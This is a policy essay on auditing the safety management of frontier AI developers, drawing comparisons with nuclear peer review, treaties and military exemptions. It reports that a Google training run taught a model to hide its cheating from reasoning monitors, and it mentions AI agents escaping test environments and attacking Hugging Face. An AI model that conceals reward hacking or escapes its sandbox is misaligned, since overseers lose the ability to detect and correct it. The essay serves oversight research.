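An auditor could start with the company's safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The auditor would then look for evidence that the company follows its framework.

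| Question | Record that would help | Person to interview |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run or a release? | Decision records, including any past order to stop | An engineer who once asked for a stop |
| Did the tests finish before the decision? | Dated test results and the release checklist | Whoever ran the last test |
| Do staff report incidents, and does the company fix the causes? | The incident log and the changes made after each entry | The person who first noticed a problem |
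| Can safety staff disagree with managers? | Reporting lines, bonus rules and written objections | Safety researchers, without their managers |
| Could someone steal the model or tamper with it? | Access logs and reports of practice break-ins | An administrator with wide access |
| Is the safety case sound? | Earlier drafts, with objections and replies | Its harshest critic inside the company |

Some of these records are much better evidence than others. A message in which a safety officer vetoed a release, and a log showing that the release stopped, are more convincing than an organisation chart showing that the officer has that power.

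Dates are among the easier things to check. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test a model's hacking ability before its own staff use it. If the test results came four days after staff got access, the company broke its promise, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Incidents are harder to audit, because a team can call an agent's escape from its test environment a configuration error and leave it out of the log. Hatz mentions a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report. An auditor could also pick an outage from the engineering records, such as the one OpenAI's agents caused before the Hugging Face attack, and check whether anyone told the safety team.

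To judge how independent safety staff are, an auditor would look at their budget as well as their place on the organization chart. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). An auditor visiting while the unit existed could have compared what the company had promised it with what it received.

Auditing the whole company also reduces the risk of studying the wrong model. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions with wider permissions than the public product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. Records of the company's computing use can help show which other models it is running.

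Interviews depend on employees speaking openly, and Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why they might not, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and pay. An employee whose shares will rise in value when a model is released has a motive to keep quiet about a problem that would delay the release. But employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers, especially if the interviews are private and the law protects whistleblowers.

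### Google's misplaced penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) used the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

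Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a small training run that yielded no production model. Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

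If those features fairly measure how often the model cheated, silent cheating roughly quadrupled. For every 100 cheats at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Anyone counting only suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

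An evaluator with the finished model and its written reasoning could have found that more than a third of the cheats went unmentioned. But the evaluator would also have needed earlier versions of the model and the comparison run to learn whether the model had always behaved this way, or why.

Auditors examining Google's safety management would probably have missed the silent cheating unless somebody at Google had already measured it. But they might have found the cause by looking at the settings for the run and asking who had checked them. They could also have asked whether Google already had a rule against penalising written reasoning, whether its software enforced that rule, who noticed the mistake, and how long that took.

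The auditor would most want to know whether Google had looked for the same mistake in its other runs. Google says the affected run was not part of any production model. This is the most reassuring part of its account, and an auditor could check it against the training records. If the mistake turned up in other runs, the auditor could tell evaluators which models to test.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for both testing models and examining their developers, for a similar reason. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but the developer may still do nothing about it. Examining the developer can reveal that it never ran the test.

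### When a careful company is wrong

Even perfect records would not have helped if nobody at Google had suspected that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its cheating.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. Nuclear reviewers can compare a plant with IAEA standards based on decades of reactor engineering. AI has no settled standard for how much testing is enough to show that a model is aligned, so a management audit can judge compliance much better than adequacy.

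Compliance can also be hard to judge if the framework is vague. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative". A reviewer might have to report that a promise was too vague to check. A company could also do well in a review by promising very little. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional promises with conditional ones. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could instead name the test results that would require it to do so.

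Defenders of audits can reply that an auditor can spot haste, concealment and ignored warnings without a theory of alignment. If managers cut a month of testing to two weeks after a competitor's launch, an auditor can see that something is wrong without understanding the model. INPO's evaluators recognised that Peach Bottom's managers resisted criticism without knowing that the operators were asleep.

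This is a good reply, especially since a race between developers encourages haste. But it implies that a bad audit result is more informative than a good one. A bad result is a reason to worry about whatever the company builds next, while a good result suggests only that the company would act on a danger it had recognised.

### The White House accord, California and Europe

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with executives of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent outsider should also assess the controls,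 and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement.

This is close to a management audit because the outsider assesses the company's controls. However, the accord lets the outsider be an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might hire people who mainly test models.

In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

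| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could also arrive a month before the company has standards to audit, which is a little awkward. The auditor might use that month to improve the draft standards, but would then be judging its own advice. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

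California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, does have legal force. Passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

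As passed, SB 53 does not require an outside audit. ARI objects that such state laws do not guarantee that a company's framework is adequate. Ziosi thinks California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Even so, the law would help a future auditor, because a company cannot easily deny making promises it has published.

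The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of what happens inside the company. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Homewood and colleagues note that a 2025 draft recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. The final code, published that July, also calls for companies to assign responsibility for risks, report serious incidents and, in many cases, let independent evaluators test their models. The company therefore largely reviews its own management, because outsiders mostly examine the model.

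### Proposals for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, according to how confident the auditor can be in the result.

| Level | How long it takes | What the auditor sees | Feasible when proposed in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system and a few internal documents about it | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, decision records, computing records and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
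| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and anything else that worries the auditor | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company to detect active deception | No |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at either level may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

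Every level of this scheme includes testing models, so an audit of management alone would not qualify even for the lowest. The scheme therefore offers no way to audit rival developers without testing their models.

ARI would give the work to the US government, because it sees no healthy market of independent auditors yet. A standing team of examiners would study each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If a market develops, private auditors could take over part of the compliance work. The developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk, and the government would eventually assign another. Only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate.

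Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators is less formal but could start sooner. According to Ough, the evaluators could publish their main findings, including what access they did not get, without editorial control by Anthropic. This right is valuable because they could make public any refusal to show them something. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

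### Hired auditors and true peers

Most of these proposals involve auditors the developer hires or examiners the government employs, neither of whom is a peer in the nuclear sense. At Borssele, nearly all the outside reviewers came from other nuclear operators. The AI equivalent would be Anthropic engineers spending two weeks at Google to review its safety management.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of possible reviewer, not including rival developers. They rate the big accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews but poorly for knowledge of AI, and give specialist evaluators such as METR the opposite ratings. Among other options, they suggest hiring one of each.

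A hired auditor also wants repeat business, which gives it a reason to be lenient. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one as a client could seriously hurt a small firm. The auditor's reputation offers some protection against this, since a favourable report is not worth much if the firm is known to be lenient.

Peer reviewers don't depend on the host for their income, and they know the work. An engineer who had trained similar models might spot a misplaced penalty much sooner than an accountant. But the engineer would go back to a competitor knowing a good deal about how Google trains its models.

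Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. INPO, by contrast, borrows staff from the industry it evaluates. A waiting period makes auditors more independent, but in AI it could also leave them familiar only with models that developers have already replaced. A workable compromise might be to require a short waiting period for most auditors and add a few engineers still working in the industry, who would see only the technical questions.

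### Would INPO's conditions hold?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They concluded that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, and made five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. The industry groups include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that is probably the industry's closest equivalent to INPO. But the conditions that helped INPO are only partly present in the AI industry.

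AI developers share a reputation to some extent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares their position to that of nuclear operators facing the threat of another Three Mile Island, because a rare disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry. The accord is some evidence for this, since it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments, and three other companies also signed it.

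But a customer who loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another the same day, so a small accident may help competitors. Developers in different countries probably have even less stake in each other's safety. A Chinese developer might benefit if an accident in California led the United States to restrict its own companies.

Insurance is further behind. Frontier AI has nothing like the nuclear insurers' use of INPO's findings, and some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide on those requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to them to have explicit cover. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would have a good reason to read the audit report. That incentive may not be enough by itself, since INPO's evaluations of Peach Bottom also went to an insurer and the plant kept running.

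The US government is willing to stop AI releases, but the country does not yet have a regulator like the NRC. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A strong regulator helps peer review more if companies can predict what it will do with an honest report. Nuclear operators had a fair idea of what the NRC might do if they ignored INPO, but an AI developer that doesn't know what will get its model blocked may be reluctant to write down anything that looks bad.

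The biggest difference between the two industries is that AI developers compete directly. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so one company lost little by showing another how it ran a reactor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and try to hire the same researchers. INPO also relies on chief executives being embarrassed in front of one another, which may work less well on people who already criticise one another in public. Still, within hours, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both supported Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators and said they were willing to meet him.

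An AI version of INPO would therefore need more outside help than the original did. Permanent staff could do most of the reviewing, and a regulator could require membership. This would be less of a peer review, but developers would have fewer reasons to refuse it.

### Competition law

American and European competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. Warning one another about a security flaw is unlikely to cause legal trouble. Exchanging prices or launch dates is riskier, and agreeing to hold back a product is riskier still, because customers lose something they might have bought.

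A safety motive is not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court did not accept this as a justification.

Peer reviewers from competing developers would have a conflict of interest. If a visiting engineer from Anthropic advised Google to delay a release by two months, the advice might be excellent, but it would also benefit Anthropic. Regulators could reasonably wonder whether safety or competition had prompted it. It would be safer for the permanent staff of an independent body to write the recommendations and keep launch dates from the visitors.

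Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Encouragement from the White House does not by itself exempt them from competition law. They could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular arrangement, or Congress could pass an exemption for safety work. A narrow exemption would be wise, because companies could also use common standards to keep out smaller competitors.

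### What reviewers would learn

An audit can reveal sensitive information even without access to the model. Release checklists contain launch dates, and computing records show which lines of research the company is prioritizing. A safety case describes what a model can do and where its safeguards are weak. Homewood and colleagues also worry that a reviewer could pick up unwritten know-how about building models from conversations and could hardly forget it.

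Giving outsiders access creates a real security risk, but not an unusual one. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Banks and cloud companies still regularly let outsiders review their security. They can limit the risk by keeping sensitive papers in a reading room, recording which files each reviewer opens and splitting the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Safeguards inspectors accept a similar restriction when a state requires them to read design documents on its premises.

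Other protections would weaken the audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can be selective about what it shares, but this would also let it leave out anything embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to hand over. The auditor would then have to trust the AI that wrote the summary, as METR had to trust OpenAI's model to read most of its evidence.

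A company could redact nearly all the technical content in its decision records and still show an auditor who objected to a release, who answered and whether the tests came before the release. It could not redact a safety case as heavily, because the argument that the model is safe depends on what the model can do. An auditor who sees only heavily redacted documents can therefore tell whether a release was rushed, but is much less able to judge whether the company has good reasons for calling its model safe.

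## Military facilities and AI developers that work for the military

If an AI developer's decision records concern work for the armed forces, the government may bar auditors from seeing them. The states that wrote the nuclear treaties faced the same problem and mostly excluded military work, though each treaty excludes a different part of it.

### Where each treaty stops

Article 2 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety limits the convention to land-based civil nuclear power plants and related storage and waste facilities on the same site. This excludes submarine reactors, which are neither land-based nor civil. It also excludes reactors that only make plutonium for bombs, even if they stand next to a power station, because they are not civil.

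In 1997 states adopted a companion treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law). Article 3 excludes material in military programmes unless the state chooses to declare it or moves it permanently into an exclusively civilian programme. In the preamble, the parties recognise that states should manage the excluded material according to the treaty's objectives, but the treaty gives other governments no right to ask whether they do. Even if a state declares military waste, Article 36 lets it decide what information about the waste to classify and whether to share that information.

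The early-warning treaty that followed Chernobyl has a wider scope. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and any fuel-cycle or waste facility, whether or not they are civil. A state must warn others if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety there. A serious reactor accident on a submarine in port could therefore require a warning, even though no foreign reviewer had the right to inspect the submarine beforehand.

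Nuclear weapons are not on the treaty's list of sources whose accidents states must report. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents but need not. India called this a serious defect because civil and military fallout do the same harm. According to the declarations collected by the IAEA, India ratified anyway because the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to report all accidents. A defence minister told Parliament that Britain's promise covered accidents at military facilities that might affect another state (Hansard, 1996).

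An accident tested these promises in August 2019, when an explosion at a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that American analysts concluded Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and that a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm it. When the IAEA contacted Russia, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the site was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

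This was a poor reason if the missile had a reactor, because the treaty does not require a reactor to be peaceful. The question would then have been whether the release could affect another country. Russia said radiation in the region was at its natural level, but some of its monitoring stations had stopped transmitting after the accident, and by 13 August only two of the seven were sending data. Russia had a better case if the missile carried a simpler radioactive power source, as other analysts had suggested, because the treaty covers those only in space and in certain civilian uses.

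| Instrument | A submarine's reactor or its fuel | A nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Left out | Left out |
| Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste | Spent fuel left out, unless the state declares it or makes it permanently civilian | Left out |
| Early notification convention | Covered, if an accident could affect another state | Left out, but the five nuclear powers promised to report accidents |
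| Safeguards in a state without nuclear weapons | The state may withdraw the fuel while the submarine uses it | The state has promised not to have one |
| Safeguards in a recognised nuclear power | Left out | Left out |

### Voluntary offers and submarine fuel

The safeguards agreements of the five recognised nuclear powers are called voluntary offers. According to the preamble to Britain's agreement (UK government, 2018), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, while treaty parties in general have only undertaken to cooperate in applying them. The American offer excludes facilities with direct national security significance.

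IAEA inspectors could account for all the nuclear material at an American civil plant and still learn nothing about American warheads. Voluntary offers of inspection make the system look fairer to countries that have to accept inspections, and they give inspectors some useful practice. But a nuclear rival gains little from them, because it already knows that the other side has bombs.

States without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as powering a submarine. It must tell the IAEA and confirm that it will not use the material in a bomb. The state and the IAEA then agree when safeguards will stop and what the state will report. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns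 to peaceful use.

The IAEA's agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material it has withdrawn, but not of exactly what the navy is doing with it. If a submarine's core held 250 kg of highly enriched uranium-235, inspectors would be unable to check ten significant quantities, perhaps for decades.

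Rival states are now in dispute over this exemption. Australia is acquiring eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. In June 2026 it was still negotiating its arrangement with the IAEA, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The three partners say that the agency will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no nuclear material. In September South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss an arrangement for its own planned submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

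In November China objected that the IAEA's Board and all its member states should decide how to monitor the South Korean fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). Paragraph 14 fits the American reading better because it mentions only the agency and the state concerned. But China's wish for a wider discussion is understandable, whatever its motives, since other navies will cite these early arrangements as precedents.

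### Counting warheads

Neither peer review nor safeguards gave the nuclear rivals assurance about each other's military programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union got some assurance from arms-control treaties with each other, which they at first verified mainly by satellite. A 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles then let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases.

The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could keep the warheads covered during the count to hide their design.

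These inspections were much more intrusive than any the IAEA could carry out in either country, but their scope was narrow. An inspector who counted three warheads on a missile did not learn whether the warheads were safe from accidental detonation or whether the crew followed its procedures. American experts gained access to some Russian military storage sites after the Cold War because the United States was paying to improve security there. Russia ended most of that cooperation in 2014.

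New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the expiry left the United States and Russia without a limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They also mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

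Russia had offered to keep the limits temporarily. The United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin complained in late September that talks on a replacement should already have begun. Inspections have not resumed, but in November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

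The United States and China would matter most in an AI agreement, but they have never had a treaty for inspecting each other's nuclear forces and have no experience of doing so. The United States and Russia have that experience, but they have stopped their inspections.

### Safety inspectors with security clearance

Military nuclear sites still have accidents, so some governments have set up their own safety overseers. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that reviews safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who can reject them but has to explain why. The board does not oversee the navy's reactors.

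Britain divides the safety regulation of its military nuclear activities between two bodies. Its civil nuclear regulator licenses several defence sites, including the factory at Aldermaston that makes nuclear warheads, while a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence oversees the naval reactors and the weapons themselves. Australia set up a safety regulator for its future nuclear-powered submarines in 2025.

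Overseers like these can read classified records that no foreign reviewer would be allowed to see, and they probably reduce the risk of an accident. They only partly substitute for international review, because a rival country has no particular reason to trust them. The American board publishes many of its findings, so foreign governments can at least see that it identifies problems. But they cannot ask questions and expect answers, as they could about a civil plant under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

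### One model, many customers

Nuclear engineers can usually tell military equipment from civil equipment. A submarine's reactor, for example, is a different machine from the power reactor at Borssele, and has a different owner and staff. There have been exceptions, such as Britain's Calder Hall reactors, which made electricity for the public and plutonium for bombs. In AI, it is normal for the same technology to serve both military and civil users. A developer can train one model, sell it to the public and supply a copy to an intelligence agency, and both copies may run in data centres belonging to the same cloud company.

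In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026 the armed forces and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Dario Amodei.

Amodei was writing during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to be able to put Claude to any lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI agreed that same month to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The dispute was about what the armed forces may do with a model, but it also shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer that tries to set conditions. An auditor who wanted to see the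 classified work would have less leverage than Anthropic did.

Outsiders know less about China, where the government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that military tenders mentioned DeepSeek. The next month the Financial Times described a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese armed forces target the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation.

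DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an army can download a model and adapt it without telling the company. An auditor could then check all of DeepSeek's records and learn nothing about the military version. The same is true of any developer that publishes its weights, including American ones.

### By site, by model or by use

An agreement to audit AI developers would probably have to exclude some military work, or neither the United States nor China would sign it. Negotiators could define the excluded work in at least three ways.

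| Line drawn by | What the auditors could examine | Closest nuclear rule | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | All work at civilian offices and data centres | The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil power plants | Move the work to a military site |
| Model | The development of any model with civilian users, whoever else uses it | Safeguards, which follow nuclear material from plant to plant | Train a separate model, or never release it to the public |
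| Use | Work for civilian customers only | Paragraph 14, which exempts material while the military uses it | Call the project defence work |

Separating military from civilian AI work by site is the simplest approach to check, because a building has an address and an owner. It would work well if armed forces trained their own models in their own data centres. But when they rent space in a commercial data centre, the agreement needs a rule for sites that host both kinds of work. If a single classified job made the whole site military, a developer could exempt a huge data centre by accepting one small defence contract. If the site stayed civilian, governments would strongly object to auditors working alongside classified projects.

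Drawing the line by use would be the easiest option for governments to accept, because it keeps auditors away from everything military. It is also the weakest, since the same engineers may work on the same model for military and civilian customers. If a developer cut short its safety tests to meet a military deadline, it could call that decision military and therefore exempt from audit, even if it released the same model to the public days later.

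Drawing the line between audited and exempt work by model suits misalignment best. A model picks up its tendencies mainly in training, and every copy starts with them. If a training mistake taught a public model to hide its cheating, as happened in Google's small experimental run, the copy on a classified network would probably hide its cheating too. Auditors who examined how the developer trained and tested the public model would learn a good deal about the military copy without seeing any military work.

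Models that a developer trains further for the armed forces are difficult cases. A few days of extra training on military documents might change a model little, while months of training in cyberattack could change it substantially. A sensible rule would let auditors examine the shared part of the development and exclude only what the developer did after the military version split off. Nuclear safeguards treat submarine fuel similarly, in that inspectors can follow it until the state withdraws it from safeguards.

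### Would a civil-only audit miss the riskiest work?

An AI safety assurance scheme that excluded military work would miss some of the risk. Military customers want abilities that developers restrict for everyone else, such as breaking into computer networks. They may run a model with its filters off, on a network where the developer's staff cannot watch for misbehaviour. If an AI agent got out of control there, the incident report would be secret, and other developers would not learn from it.

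The riskiest AI work today is not necessarily military. Commercial developers train the most capable models and use them to speed up their own research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, which a civil-only audit of the company could have covered. For now, such an audit would probably miss more of the danger from how people use models than from how developers build them.

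This could change quickly if audits gave companies a reason to relabel their work as military. A developer could easily present a test of hacking ability as defence research, because armed forces do want to know the result. A government might also prefer to classify a new model before a rival's auditors arrived. And the government that decides what counts as military would be one of the developer's customers, so it might not want an auditor to delay the work.

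Nuclear peer review has given states little reason to relabel their power stations as military sites. The reviewers only make recommendations, and it would be hard to falsely present a reactor that supplies a city with electricity as a weapons plant. There would be a stronger incentive to avoid AI audits because they could expose secrets to a competitor. Moving a project to a classified network may also take little more than a new contract and some security clearances.

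The Joint Convention covers material once it moves permanently to civilian use, and negotiators could adopt a similar rule to limit the relabelling of civilian AI models as military. Once a developer had released a model to the public, its training records would stay open to audit, even if the armed forces later adopted it. The rule should also cover models that the developer's own staff use for ordinary commercial work, because unreleased models would otherwise escape audit.

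Another useful idea in paragraph 14 is to report the size of an exemption without revealing its purpose. A developer could declare each year what share of its computing power went to excluded military work. If the share rose from 5 to 40 per cent in the year after audits began, the other side would have good reason to suspect that the developer had relabelled other work as military, even without knowing what the projects were. The other side could also use the figure to judge how much weight to give a favourable report on the rest of the company.

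Governments may resist reporting even the amount of computing a military project uses, since it could reveal how ambitious the project is. They could report a range instead of an exact figure. For accidents, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the better model. An AI version could require a warning whenever an agent escapes into another country's networks, whether the agent came from a chatbot company or an army. Given the White Sea explosion, negotiators would be wise to write military cases into the agreement instead of relying on promises.

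## Can a review by invitation reassure a rival?

Suppose the United States and China agree on which AI work is military and open the rest to invited reviewers. A team spends three weeks at a Chinese developer and writes a favourable report. To know how much weight to give the report, American officials would have to ask how likely the same team would have been to write a favourable report about a careless developer.

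A favourable report should reassure a rival only if developers that find their hazards and keep them under control are much more likely to receive one than developers that don't. If careless developers get good reports almost as often as careful ones, the rival's beliefs should barely change.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the officials start out 70 per cent confident that the developer is sound. Sound developers get a clean report 95 per cent of the time, and unsound ones get one 80 per cent of the time because the reviewers are easily satisfied. Out of 1,000 such developers, 665 of the 700 sound ones and 240 of the 300 unsound ones get a clean report. Only 665 of the 905 clean reports go to sound developers, so a clean report raises the officials' confidence only from 70 to about 73 per cent.

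If a stricter team gives clean reports to only 20 per cent of unsound developers, 60 of them receive one. Of the 725 clean reports, 665 then go to sound developers, so confidence in a clean report rises to about 92 per cent.

The general rule is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two chances. The officials start with odds of 7 to 3 that the developer is sound. The lenient review multiplies those odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, and the strict one by 95/20, or 4.75.

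The lenient team, however, gives bad reports to 35 sound developers and 60 unsound ones, so a bad report cuts the rival's confidence that a developer is sound from 70 to 37 per cent. After a strict review, a bad report would cut it to 13 per cent. Even a lenient review can therefore provide a useful warning, provided the rival sees the report.

In the earlier example of an AI race, checks deterred cheating only if the chance of timely discovery was above 40 per cent. The lenient team catches 20 per cent of unsound developers and the strict team 80 per cent, so only the strict team would deter cheating.

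Many of the features that make a review easy to invite also help an unsound host pass it. The table starts with the strict review and changes one feature at a time. The numbers are invented.

| What the host controls | Example | Unsound developer's chance of a clean report | Rival's confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The strict review | 20% | 92% |
| The site | Half of unsound hosts keep the reviewers away from the site with the fault | 60% | 79% |
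| The date | A quarter of the faults that reviewers would have caught are out of sight by the time they arrive | 40% | 85% |
| The choice of reviewers | The host turns down the strictest, and the rest catch 70% of unsound developers | 30% | 88% |
| Publication | The host holds three separate reviews and publishes only the best | 49% | 83% |
| The measurements | Half of unsound hosts fool the team with false figures | 60% | 79% |
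| What happens afterwards | One sound developer in ten turns careless within a year | 20% | 83% a year later |

These effects add up quickly. If half of unsound developers steer the reviewers to the wrong site, and half of the rest fool them with false figures, the team catches 20 per cent of unsound developers instead of 80. The strict review then performs like the lenient one, although the reviewers are as able as before.

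Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to fix. A host can publish only its best report if nobody outside knows about the others. If it had to announce every review beforehand, a missing report would be a bad sign.

In the last row, unlike the others, the reviewers were right at the time. But the host has no duty to act on their advice or keep up its standards, so the report becomes less reliable as it ages.

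### Astravets

Belarus built its first nuclear power plant at Astravets, about 40 km from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. It invited two sets of foreign reviewers, but Lithuania still wants the plant stopped.

The first review was a five-day IAEA mission, held in Minsk in January 2017, on whether the plant could withstand external hazards such as earthquakes. The IAEA's *Safety of the Belarusian NPP against Site Specific External Hazards* (2017) lists four IAEA staff, one of them a press officer, and two outside experts, from France and Hungary.

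The host can choose which modules such a mission covers. Michail Demčenko, the head of Lithuania's nuclear regulator VATESI, said in The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn’t look into Lithuanian concerns over Belarusian N-plant* that the mission to Belarus covered one or two of six possible modules. He objected that the experts had not examined how Belarus chose the site, one of Lithuania's main worries.

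Linas Linkevičius, then Lithuania's foreign minister, had predicted in Belsat's *Something to hide at NPP?* that Belarus would pick the modules and then publicise the positive findings. But the IAEA itself publicised them when one of its directors, who had been on the team, announced that Belarus had taken appropriate steps to protect the plant "against the worst credible external event".

That may well have been true. But the reviewers did not examine the choice of site, so they would have written the same report whether Belarus had chosen well or badly. The ratio of the two chances on that question was therefore 1, and the report gave Lithuania no reason to change its mind about the site.

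The plant's operator, Belarusian NPP, replied that Belarus had worked out the modules with IAEA experts, in full compliance with a recommendation from the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on assessing environmental harm across borders. The reply is rather weak, because the recommendation, as the operator quotes it, included assessing the criteria and research behind the choice of site.

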